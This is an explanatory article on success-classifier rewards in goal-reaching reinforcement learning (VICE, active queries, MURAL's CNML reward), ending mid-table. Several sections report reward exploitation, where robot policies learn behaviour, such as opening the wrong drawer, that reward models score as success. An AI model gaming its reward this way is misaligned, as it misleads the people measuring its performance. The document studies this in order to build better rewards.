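# Uncertainty-aware classifier rewards learned from examples of success in goal-reaching reinforcement learning

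## Background: using examples of success as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Someone has to decide what earns reward, and for many tasks that is the hardest part. In one line of research, the user supplies examples of states in which the task is already done, instead of writing a formula for the reward. A classifier learns to tell those states from the ones the program visits, and its output serves as the reward.

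Ordinary classifiers make confident mistakes when used as rewards. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proposed a classifier that accounts for its own uncertainty, using a statistical technique called conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML). They claimed that the classifier's score could both steer the program towards success and make it explore.

### A robot arm and a door

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) includes a task in which a simulated Sawyer robot arm must open a cabinet door to 45 degrees. Li and colleagues used a simpler version of this task, which will serve as a running example.

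The learning program is the *agent*, and the world it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state*, which here is four numbers: the three-dimensional position of the arm's end and the angle of the door. It picks an *action*, a velocity for the arm in each of the three directions. A hook joins the arm to the door. The door starts each attempt at a random angle between 0 and 15 degrees, and the attempt succeeds if the door ends up within 0.035 radians (about two degrees) of the target.

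The agent picks actions using its *policy*, here a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. Each step has a numerical *reward*, and training changes the policy to increase the sum of rewards. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a *discount factor* for every step of delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a factor of 0.99, the value Li and colleagues also used, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore does slightly better by opening the door sooner.

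Most of the systems discussed here also use a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that the agent continues to learn from. For the door task, the buffer held up to 500,000 steps.

### Why not just write the reward down?

Anyone could write a reward by hand for the four-number door task. The simulator reports the door's angle, so the reward could be the negative of the gap between that angle and 45 degrees. Having the angle makes the task a convenient test, because experimenters can always check the agent against the right answer, but it also makes the task easier than the ones that motivate the research.

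In the version by Singh and colleagues, the agent sees only a 48-by-48-pixel camera image, which does not directly give the door's angle. Engineers have measured such quantities in laboratories by fitting accelerometers to doors, pointing thermal cameras at liquids and tracking objects with motion capture. Each new task needs its own equipment, and the reward works only where that equipment is installed.

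A reward can also be easy to write but wrong. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for picking up dirt could keep dumping the dirt and picking it up again. The safest reward for the door task would be 1 when the door stands at 45 degrees and 0 otherwise. This reward is correct, but an arm that has never opened the door gets 0 for everything it tries, so it has nothing to learn from.

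### What a success example contains

A *success example* is a user-supplied state in which the task is already complete. In the door task, it is a state of the arm and door with the door at 45 degrees. Li and colleagues gave their agent 150 of these examples.

Unlike an example of success, a demonstration contains the whole sequence of states and actions by which an expert pulled the door open. People usually have to record one by moving the robot's arm by hand or steering it remotely. Fu and colleagues describe examples of success as showing *what* the outcome is rather than *how* to reach it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that users can therefore give examples for tasks they could not perform with the robot's body. A person with two hands can open the door and photograph it for a robot with one arm, or look for pictures of open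 doors on the internet.

A set of examples also gives more information than a single goal state. Singh and colleagues had a real robot put a book into any free slot on a shelf. One goal image would have restricted the robot to one slot, whereas examples of both slots let it choose the nearer one. For the door, a varied set can show that the door's angle matters but the arm's exact position does not. Eysenbach and colleagues note that with exactly one success example, the problem becomes ordinary goal-reaching.

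What the examples leave out is how likely each state is to be a success. Write p_U for the frequencies with which the user meets states. Bayes' rule then gives

p(success | state) = p_U(state | success) × p_U(success) / p_U(state).

The examples are samples from the first factor only. If a user completes a task in two ways, we cannot tell from the examples which way works more reliably unless we also know how often the user tried each. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that every method of this kind has to add an assumption about p_U(state), and that earlier methods, including VICE, implicitly assumed that the user visits states as often as they occur in the agent's own data. So in this literature, a state's "probability of success" depends on the other states in the classifier's training data as well as on the state itself.

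Researchers still pose the problem this way. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) gives the agent no rewards or demonstrations, only a finite set of example states in which the task is complete.

### The VICE loop

A *success classifier* is a model that estimates the probability p that a state is a success. Training it requires negative examples as well as successes, but the user has supplied only successes. The obvious approach is to collect some states with a random policy, label them as failures, and train the classifier once. A classifier that is never updated afterward is called a *frozen classifier*.

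Fu and colleagues retrained the classifier throughout learning instead. Their method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), runs as follows.

1. The user supplies success examples, and the program starts with an untrained policy and an untrained classifier.
2. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The program labels all these states as failures. Nobody inspects them.
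4. It retrains the classifier to separate the success examples (label 1) from the recorded states (label 0).
5. It computes rewards from the new classifier, updates the policy to collect more of them, and returns to step 2.

The recorded states are *on-policy negatives*, meaning they come from the agent's current behaviour. The original algorithm also needed an action to go with each success example, which a photograph doesn't provide. Singh and colleagues removed that requirement by sampling the missing actions from the current policy. They also drew negatives from the replay buffer, which kept older states in the pool and meant the robot needed far less practice.

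Step 3 looks like a mistake. Once the agent has learned to open the door, the program will label an open door as a failure. The success examples pull the other way, though. Suppose the training set holds equal numbers of both kinds, and let q(s) be the share of success examples at state s and π(s) the share of the agent's visits there. The best possible classifier then outputs

p(s) = q(s) / (q(s) + π(s)).

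The classifier's score is close to 1 in states that are common among the examples but that the agent rarely visits. If the agent visits states exactly as often as they occur among the examples, the score is one half everywhere. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to using an unrestricted classifier as a lasting reward. They instead built the policy's action probability π(a|s) into the classifier, an approach that VICE adopted. The classifier's output is then D = f / (f + π(a|s)), where f is learned and remains informative after D has settled at one half.

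This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces fake images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. In VICE, the classifier is the discriminator, the success examples are the real images, and the policy is the generator, which produces states by acting. This alternation is still in use. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) repeats the same cycle of sampling, updating the discriminator, estimating the reward and updating the policy, but uses full expert trajectories instead of success examples.

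### Three ways to turn a score into a reward

Papers in this area differ in what they do with the classifier's output. Li and colleagues use p itself in MURAL. Singh and colleagues use log p. VICE uses log D − log(1 − D), the log-odds, which *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still employs. If D is simply the score p, the three compare like this (natural logarithms):

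| Score p | log p | log p − log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

Between the first two rows, p barely changes, while log p and the log-odds each rise by about 2.3. As p approaches 1, log p levels off but the log-odds keep rising. With VICE's special form of D, the log-odds equal log f − log π(a|s), which is a log-probability reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. Reinforcement learning with this bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

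The choice can affect comparisons between methods, because switching from VICE to MURAL may change the scale of the reward as well as the classifier.

### Scores too high and scores too low

All the classifiers so far are trained by *maximum likelihood*, which aims to find the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. A *plain classifier reward* is a reward computed from such a classifier with no estimate of uncertainty. It can fail in two opposite ways.

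*Exploitation* means that the agent earns high reward in states the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Singh and colleagues attribute this problem to states unlike those in the classifier's training data. Suppose a frozen classifier has seen only nearly closed doors and doors at 45 degrees, and the arm moves into a position that appears in neither group. The training data don't determine the score there, which could be 0.9. With p as its reward and a discount of 0.99, an agent would collect 90 by staying in that position forever. Reaching a real success with the same score 15 steps away and staying there would yield about 77, ignoring any reward on the way. The agent would therefore stay in the first position instead of opening the door.

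On-policy negatives correct a false success only after the agent visits it. The program then labels that state a failure, and the next round of training lowers its score. In the VICE paper's simulated tasks, the retrained classifier did better than a frozen one.

*Vanishing reward* is the opposite error, in which the classifier scores all visited states near zero, so the agent cannot tell better states from worse ones. Maximum likelihood training readily leads to it. Suppose the arm has so far pushed the door to various angles up to 30 degrees. All of those states are labelled 0, and a flexible neural network can separate them from the success examples at 45 degrees. Once it does, training keeps pushing their scores closer to 0, because each decrease makes the labels more probable. The door at 30 degrees then gets almost the same reward as the closed door. The labelling that corrects exploitation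 therefore also drives these scores down.

Taking the logarithm of the classifier's probability helps only somewhat. Singh and colleagues report that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, but they also found that neural networks tend to draw a hard boundary between the classes, which gives the agent little more guidance than a 0-or-1 reward. A logarithm can magnify the difference between scores of one in a million and one in a billion, but training doesn't guarantee that the higher score goes to the state where the door is open wider.

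Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), the MURAL team's own plain-language account, attributes the vanishing rewards to overconfidence. Overconfidence is measured against *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about three in ten of all the states it scores at 0.3 are successes. Because a success classifier's training labels call every visited state a failure, whether or not it was one, the classifier can be well calibrated to those labels but poorly calibrated to actual success.

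### Guidance and novelty

A vanishing reward lacks *guidance*, the tendency to rise as the agent nears success, including in states the agent has not yet reached. A reward with good guidance would be higher with the door open 30 degrees than with it open 10, even if the arm had never opened it past 15.

Papers that use a classifier's score to guide an agent towards success usually call this "reward shaping", in a loose sense of the term. In the strict sense, which Fu, Luo and Levine take from a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Adding this term does not change which policy is best. Using a classifier's score has no such guarantee, because the score may rise gradually towards success or towards some other state.

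The other standard way to help an agent without a reward signal is a *novelty bonus*, extra reward for reaching rarely visited states, whatever the task. The bonus gets the arm moving, but it rewards waving the hook in an unfamiliar corner as much as pulling the door to an unfamiliar angle, and a large state space has many unfamiliar states that are irrelevant to opening the door.

Li and colleagues want a single score to both encourage exploration and guide the agent toward the goal. For each state, conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) refits the classifier once with that state labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, then compares how well each label fits. If the state is unlike anything in the data, both labels fit easily and the score is near one half.

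To work as hoped, the CNML score has to guide the agent by rising towards success in places the agent has not been. It also has to drive exploration, and do so better than a novelty bonus added to a plain classifier reward. Finally, it has to resist exploitation by the agent. This last requirement is the most worrying, because exploitation begins with scores that are too high where the classifier has no data, and CNML deliberately raises scores in such places.

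## Experiments on how plain classifier rewards fail

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows, on video, a robot arm exploiting a classifier reward. The arm should push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward is the classifier's success probability. An accompanying plot shows this probability at 1.0 even though the object is not on the marker. The arm has learned to move in a peculiar way that did not appear among the classifier's negative examples.

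The clip shows that exploitation happens, but not how much it hurts performance or what prevents it. To learn that, we need to compare rewards on the same task, as the original VICE paper does.

### A frozen classifier against VICE

Fu and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Maze, the agent has to move a point through a small maze, which it sees from above in 64-by-64-pixel images. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to crawl to a spot 3 metres from where it starts. In Pusher, a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a target, again using camera images. The agents had 1,000 success states for Maze, 500 for Ant and 10,000 for Pusher.

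For each task, Fu and colleagues trained agents on three rewards. The first came from a frozen classifier trained to distinguish the success states from an equal number of states that a random policy reached. The second came from VICE. The third was the true binary reward, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 everywhere else.

The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five trials, under the paper's ALL query. In this setting the agent tries to achieve success at every time step, so the objective penalizes each step spent away from the goal.

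| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In the Ant task, the robot started 3 metres from its target, and with the frozen classifier it had barely got closer by the end. Under the ANY query, which requires only that success happen at least once, it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than where it started. The Pusher results were very consistent, with a spread of only 0.01 around each of the two classifier averages. In Maze the spreads were 0.29 and 0.19, so five trials are weak evidence that VICE was better there.

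VICE also beat the true binary reward on Ant and Pusher, even though the agent was never told when it had succeeded. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances between arm, block and goal. Its classifier must have given some guidance before the agent first reached the goal region, where the binary reward begins. So retraining on on-policy negatives can make the reward vanish, but doesn't always.

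The on-policy negatives are the most plausible cause of VICE's improvement over the frozen classifier, since a random policy won't supply negatives from the places a trained agent goes. But VICE also keeps training for much longer, builds the policy's action probability into the classifier, and uses the log-odds as its reward. Testing a classifier with VICE's form but only random-policy negatives would have helped separate these effects, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

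The distances also aren't enough to determine how the frozen classifier failed. An ant that ended 2.71 from its target may have found a pose with a falsely high score, or it may have received almost the same score everywhere. Moving away from the target suggests exploitation, but aimless wandering could produce the same distance. Distinguishing the two failures would require the classifier's scores for the states where the agents ended up.

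### Asking a person about the most promising states

Ten thousand success images are a lot for a user to provide. Singh and colleagues tried to use only 80 per task and have a person label some of the states the robot reached. They called the method reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). At fixed intervals, the program takes the state with the highest score since the last query and shows its image to the person, who answers whether the task is complete. The program then adds the labeled image to the training data and updates the classifier.

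VICE-RAQ combines these questions with VICE's on-policy negatives. A "no" adds nothing to the data, because VICE already labels every visited state a failure, but a "yes" adds a new success example. The questions are therefore mainly useful for identifying real successes that VICE would otherwise count only as failures, whereas in plain RAQ they can expose false successes.

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a real Sawyer arm, using only camera images as input. They measured each success rate over ten trials of the final policy.

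| Task | Human labels | Practice time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | about 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | about 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in a free slot | 75 | about 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The frozen classifier failed in all 30 trials. Neither remedy was reliable alone, since VICE never succeeded on the mug task and RAQ never succeeded on the book task. I would not read much into this difference between them, because training runs vary a good deal. In the simulated version of the door task, where Singh and colleagues repeated training five times, VICE and RAQ each succeeded in some runs and failed in others. VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success across the runs.

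A standard rule in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to ask people to label, is to pick the example with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose label the classifier is least sure of. Singh and colleagues found that this did not work well, and that asking about the highest-scoring state worked best of the rules they tried. They give no figures for this comparison, so the finding rests on their experience rather than a reported measurement.

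Their explanation is convincing, though. The robot needs a classifier without false successes in states the policy can reach, not one that is accurate everywhere. Only states with high scores can be false successes, and the policy is trained to reach those states, so an error there will soon affect its behaviour. A state with a score of one half may be ambiguous for many reasons unrelated to the task.

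The entropy rule misses the worst errors by construction. For a score p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.08 at p = 0.99, and it is zero at the score of 1.0 in Singh's video. By this measure the classifier had no uncertainty about a state it had scored wrongly, so the entropy rule would have chosen almost any other state to query first.

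This is evidence against using uncertainty to fix false positives when the uncertainty comes from the classifier's own score. It is weaker evidence against methods that get their uncertainty from another source. CNML can lower a confident score if the data would have fit the opposite label just as easily. Singh and colleagues suggested adding a measure of model uncertainty, such as a Bayesian neural network, to reduce the number of questions. But lowering a false score from 1.0 to 0.5 only partly fixes the problem if everything else the agent has visited scores near zero.

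### Too little signal, or a misleading one

The opposite failure appears in a maze that Li and colleagues used to motivate MURAL. The agent starts in the top left corner of an S-shaped corridor, and the success examples are in the bottom right. Li and colleagues trained ordinary maximum likelihood classifiers and mapped the reward at each position.

Once trained to convergence, the classifier gave a high reward around the success examples and a negligible reward elsewhere, so it helped the agent no more than a binary reward would.

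The door task can put numbers on this effect of training. Take visited angles up to 30 degrees, success examples at 45, and a logistic curve centred halfway between as the classifier:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 37.5))).

The steepness is set by k. At k = 0.2, a door at 30 degrees scores 0.18 and a door at 10 degrees scores 0.004, which is a useful difference. At k = 1, those scores fall to about 0.0006 and one in a trillion. A steeper curve always fits the labels better, so k keeps growing as long as training continues.

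Taking the logarithm would restore the slope here, but it might not in a maze. Li and colleagues point out that a neural network's boundary there can fall anywhere between the failures and the successes. They compare the problem to a known difficulty with GANs, where a perfect discriminator gives the generator no gradient to learn from.

The usual remedies are to stop training early or to use *weight decay*, which penalises large weights in the network. Both would help in the door example by keeping k small. In the maze they made the reward smoother but created false peaks, and the resulting map did not accurately show where the goal was. An agent that climbs towards a false peak has no reason to continue down the corridor.

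A smooth classifier struggles partly because it tends to give similar scores to similar coordinates. Two points on either side of a wall have nearly the same coordinates, but the path between them may be long. Smoothing works so well on the door task because nothing blocks the door between 10 and 45 degrees.

Smoothing can still help in practice. When Li and colleagues tuned VICE for this same maze, they chose a weight decay of 0.005 over none. Singh and colleagues used another smoothing method, *mixup*, which trains the classifier on blends of two inputs with labels blended in the same proportion. Mixup greatly improved results in their simulated door-opening and ball-picking tasks but slightly worsened them in pushing. The maze maps show one way regularisation can go wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens.

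### Does exploitation persist in newer reward models?

Instead of training a separate classifier for each task, many researchers now use a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, to evaluate a robot's attempt against a written instruction. Because these models are trained on much more data, they might have fewer errors for a policy to exploit.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOLE-R1* by training robots from scratch with such models as the only source of reward. They report that policies quickly found behaviour that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro rated highly even though the task was not done. Robots trained with their own reward model, SOLE-R1, succeeded at 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for the rival models. Its training data included deliberately bad attempts, made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations and playing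 parts of real videos backwards. However, the number of solved tasks does not measure exploitation, because a robot can also fail when its reward gives it too little information.

*RoboReward* (2026) includes examples of large errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it should have placed it on, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open. The earlier classifiers made both kinds of error too, although these hand-picked examples don't show how common the errors are.

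A simple way to reduce false positives is to count an attempt as a success only when the classifier is confident. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its model passed too many failed attempts when asked for a plain yes or no. Requiring the model to give "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of false positives. *PAKT* (2026) uses a similar threshold for reinforcement learning in four assembly tasks, where the robot earns 1 when a classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. But a threshold doesn't correct confident mistakes, and it discards any guidance in the scores below it.

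Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurements, in *CriticHack*. They fine-tuned robot policies on frozen reward models, then checked what the policies had learned using the simulator's records, which the reward models never saw. In the main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They also counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead.

Before fine-tuning, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-drawer mistake in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points after fine-tuning. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are vision-language reward models for robots.

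| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a physical Franka arm, training on Robometer raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised the wrong-drawer rate from 8.3% to 24.2%. Anyone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training was working. Training on true completion raised the success rate to 20.0% and the wrong-drawer rate to 10.0%.

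Robometer also looked accurate on the standard test. If we draw one success and one failure at random from the initial policy's attempts, the success gets the higher score 85% of the time. With only wrong-drawer failures, this drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because in most of the failures the robot achieved very little, which makes them easy to score correctly.

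Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If β is the strength of the penalty and r the reward, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when

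average reward of that outcome > average reward of all attempts.

Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all its attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above the overall average, so both became more common. They mostly replaced attempts that had scored close to zero, so the slightly higher score for successes was not enough to keep wrong-drawer failures from increasing.

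Luo and colleagues also tested this explanation by making a prediction about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The robot was mainly choosing between the two cubes, so their scores had to be compared with each other rather than with the average of all attempts. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

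A high threshold would not have helped with the drawer task. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt as a success once the predicted probability passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, the probability passed 0.6 in 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes. Training more gently slowed the growth of this mistake but did not stop it.

Better negatives did help when Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for this specific task on outcomes that the simulator had labelled. The classifier scored wrong-drawer failures below the average, and fine-tuning on it raised success without raising those failures, even though the classifier was frozen. Singh and colleagues had already written in 2019 that a frozen classifier can avoid exploitation only if its negatives cover the whole state space, but nobody has such negatives in advance for a new task.

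These results don't carry over directly to VICE or MURAL. Both retrain on the agent's own states, so they would soon label an open upper drawer as a failure after the agent opened it. Their success examples would also show the middle drawer open, whereas Robometer had to identify the drawer from a sentence, which it did poorly. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still ranked attempts that opened the middle one higher.

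The drawer results show a limit on what uncertainty can fix. In Singh's video, the arm exploited a movement unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and CNML should lower overconfident scores in such states. But open drawers are common in the kind of robot videos Robometer was trained on. Its error was to count the wrong drawer, which a method that looks for unfamiliar states would probably have missed.

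## How conditional normalized maximum likelihood produces a reward

A plain classifier can give an unusual arm position a score of 1.0 either because its training data rule out a lower score or because the data contain nothing similar and training happened to produce that score. CNML's two refits distinguish these cases.

### Two refits for every state

Li and colleagues compute the reward for a state s from a dataset D of success examples (label 1) and visited states (label 0) as follows.

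1. Add s to D as a failure and fit the classifier by maximum likelihood. Let p₀ be the probability of failure that this classifier gives at s.
2. Take that entry out, add s to D as a success, and fit again. Let p₁ be the probability of success that this second classifier gives at s.
3. Normalize: r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

Because p₁ and p₀ come from different fits, they usually add up to more than 1. Dividing each by their sum gives two probabilities that add up to 1.

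Suppose the arm has held the door near 10 degrees hundreds of times, and s is another state like these. The failure refit changes almost nothing, so p₀ is close to 1. The success refit has to fit one success among hundreds of nearly identical failures, which a smooth classifier can't do without fitting the failures badly. So p₁ and the reward both stay small. If s is unlike anything in D, p₁ and p₀ are usually both close to 1, so the reward is close to one half.

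In the full algorithm, r(s) replaces the plain classifier reward in the VICE loop. Computing the reward for each state requires two complete training runs. Zhou and Levine (2020) point out in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* that this can take hours per prediction for a large neural network, so in practice researchers use approximations.

### Why this formula?

The formula solves a worst-case prediction problem. A predictor must assign probabilities q(success) and q(failure) at s before it receives the true label y, and its *log-loss* is then −log q(y). The label may come from any source, including an adversary, so no predictor can guarantee a low loss. The aim is instead to do nearly as well as a predictor with more information. The difference between their losses is the *regret*.

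The choice of rival matters a great deal. Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, use a rival that knows all the labels, including the one at s, but not which of the points is the test. It must also pick a model from the same class as the predictor. The best it can do is choose the model that fits D and s together, which is the refit with the true label. The predictor's regret is therefore

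log p₁ − log q(success) if s is a success, and

log p₀ − log q(failure) if s is a failure.

With q(success) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀), both expressions equal log(p₁ + p₀). Any other choice lowers the probability of one label, which raises the regret for that label above log(p₁ + p₀). CNML is therefore the *minimax* rule, the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

If the rival knew which point was the test, it could ignore D and pick whichever model fitted the label at s best. Fogel and Feder show what this would do to the rule by choosing the model that maximizes

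log p(label of s) + λ log p(labels in D).

At λ = 1 this is CNML. As λ grows, the label of s has less effect and the rule approaches ordinary maximum likelihood. At λ = 0 the training data have no effect, so the predictions are useless. They also concede that the comparison is a little unfair to the rival, since the predictor is given the identity of the test point.

### The reward is not the uncertainty

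Fogel and Feder use the regret, log(p₁ + p₀), to measure uncertainty at s. It is zero when the added label doesn't change the fit. It can't be negative, because fitting s as a success never gives success a lower probability at s than fitting it as a failure does. With two labels it can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches only when each refit gives its added label probability 1. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) still gives the one-step result in this form, with the regret as the logarithm of the normalizer.

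The reward is a different number. If the failure label fits perfectly, then p₀ = 1 and

r = 1 − e^(−regret),

so more uncertainty means more reward. If the success label fits perfectly, then p₁ = 1 and

r = e^(−regret),

so more uncertainty means less. CNML in effect adds a bonus for uncertainty to states that look like failures and subtracts a penalty from states that look like successes.

This also makes a reward of one half ambiguous. Suppose a state occurs 100 times among the success examples and 100 times among the visited states, and the classifier can set that state's score independently of all others. Each refit assigns a probability of 101/201 to the label it adds, so the reward is 0.5 and the regret is about 0.005. A state the classifier has never seen also gets a reward of 0.5, but its regret is 0.69. Li and colleagues pass only the reward r to the agent, so the agent cannot distinguish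 these two states.

### From data compression to classifiers

The mathematics comes from data compression, where an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p. In 1987, Yurii Shtarkov looked for a single code that would never be much longer than the best code chosen in hindsight. His solution, *normalized maximum likelihood* (NML), assigns each sequence the highest probability that any model in the class gives it, divided by the sum of these maxima over all possible sequences. Jorma Rissanen extended NML to general parametric models in 1996, as part of a theory that treats learning as compression.

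NML is hard to use for prediction because its normalizing sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms for just 100 binary labels. Its probabilities for sequences of different lengths are also inconsistent with each other, so they don't define a process that generates symbols one at a time. Rissanen and Roos solved both problems in *Conditional NML Universal Models* (2007) by holding the past symbols fixed and normalizing over only the next one, which reduces the sum to two terms for a binary label. They note that Shtarkov had already found the resulting formula for binary sequences.

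Their rule is not quite the one in MURAL, though. Rissanen and Roos normalize the likelihood of the *whole* sequence, new symbol included. Li and colleagues normalize only the probability of the new label. Roos and Rissanen, in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*, distinguish the two versions and work out what they predict after a run of identical symbols. Applied to a run of failures, their formulas give these probabilities that the next outcome is a success:

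| Failures so far | Whole-sequence version | New-label version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The right-hand column is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of each outcome before computing the frequency. Li and colleagues' theorem relating the reward to visit counts is this rule applied to each state separately. In practice, the new-label version keeps rewarding a state for longer as the agent returns to it.

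Fogel and Feder applied the new-label version to supervised learning, where each label comes with an input, and called it predictive normalized maximum likelihood. Zhou and Levine then used it to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks. A year later, MURAL used it to compute a reward.

### Five data points on a line

To illustrate the rule, suppose the states are positions along a corridor. The agent has visited 0, 1 and 2, which count as failures, and the user has supplied success examples at 8 and 9. The classifier is a logistic regression, p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx))), with no restriction on a or b. The numbers below are an original calculation, not results from a paper. Where the fit keeps improving as b grows, the table gives the limit.

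| State | p₁ | p₀ | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14, unvisited | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| −3, unvisited | 0.22 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1, visited | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 2, visited | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 5, unvisited | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 8, success example | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 9, success example | 1 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 10, unvisited | 1 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

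If we label state 5 a failure, the curve can rise steeply between 5 and 8 and fit all six points. If we label it a success, the curve can rise between 2 and 5 and again fit all six points. Both probabilities tend to 1, so the reward is 0.5. The same is true for every position strictly between 2 and 8.

At state 1 the failure label again fits perfectly. The success label doesn't, because the data then contain both a success and a failure at 1, with failures on either side, and a logistic curve can only rise or fall. The best fit gives success a probability of 0.25 at state 1, which normalizes to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

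An ordinary maximum likelihood fit to the original five points would give all the visited states a score of zero in the limit. CNML keeps their scores above zero and rewards the agent for stepping past 2 into the gap, which solves that part of the vanishing reward problem. Within the gap, however, the agent gets 0.5 at both 3 and 7, even though 7 is closer to success.

At the left end of the corridor, the agent has never visited −3, yet this state earns slightly less reward than state 1, which it has visited. To fit a success at −3, the curve would need to be high there, low from 0 to 2 and high again at 8, and no logistic curve has that shape. The state's novelty therefore does not raise its reward. Much farther left, the reward is higher. At −14, the three successes have the same average position as the three failures, so the best curve is flat, p₁ is 0.5 and the reward is one third. Farther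 out still, the reward climbs towards one half.

At the other end, the unvisited state 10 gets a slightly higher reward than both success examples. An agent that overshot the goal and reached state 10 would keep earning that reward until the program added those visits to the negative examples.

### The model class decides what is unfamiliar

Li and colleagues describe CNML as predicting a uniform distribution on inputs the classifier has not seen. Whether it does depends on the classifier, as state −3 shows. CNML measures whether the model class could fit either label, which is related to distance from the data but not the same.

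Fogel and Feder's simulation shows that regret can be high even for familiar inputs. They used models with one success probability to the left of a threshold and another to the right, and drew training inputs uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Although training points were spread across the whole interval, the regret was highest in a band around the true threshold, where one more label could move the fitted threshold. The band narrowed with more data, and outside it the regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training points.

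Zhou and Levine's maps of a logistic regression in two dimensions fit the usual description much better. The CNML probabilities are near one half over most of the plane away from the training points. At one query point, the ordinary classifier confidently predicts one class, but refitting it with either label for that point gives a classifier consistent with all the data. The contrast with the corridor is probably due to the extra dimension, because a straight boundary in a plane can pivot around the data to put a distant point on either side, while a boundary on a line can only slide.

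A classifier at the other extreme can set the score of each state separately. It can fit any label at any new state, so every unvisited state gets exactly 0.5, whether it lies next to the goal or in the opposite corner. The agent then gets an exploration bonus at every unvisited state but no guidance toward the goal. Zhou and Levine warn that very expressive models can have this problem and suggest restricting the model class, either by keeping parameters close to the original fit or by penalizing large weights during the refits. In their two-dimensional example, a larger penalty made the predictions less conservative.

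A restriction also puts a slope back into the corridor. Suppose b can't exceed 1. By the same kind of calculation as before, the rewards become:

| State | CNML, b at most 1 | Plain classifier, b at most 1 |
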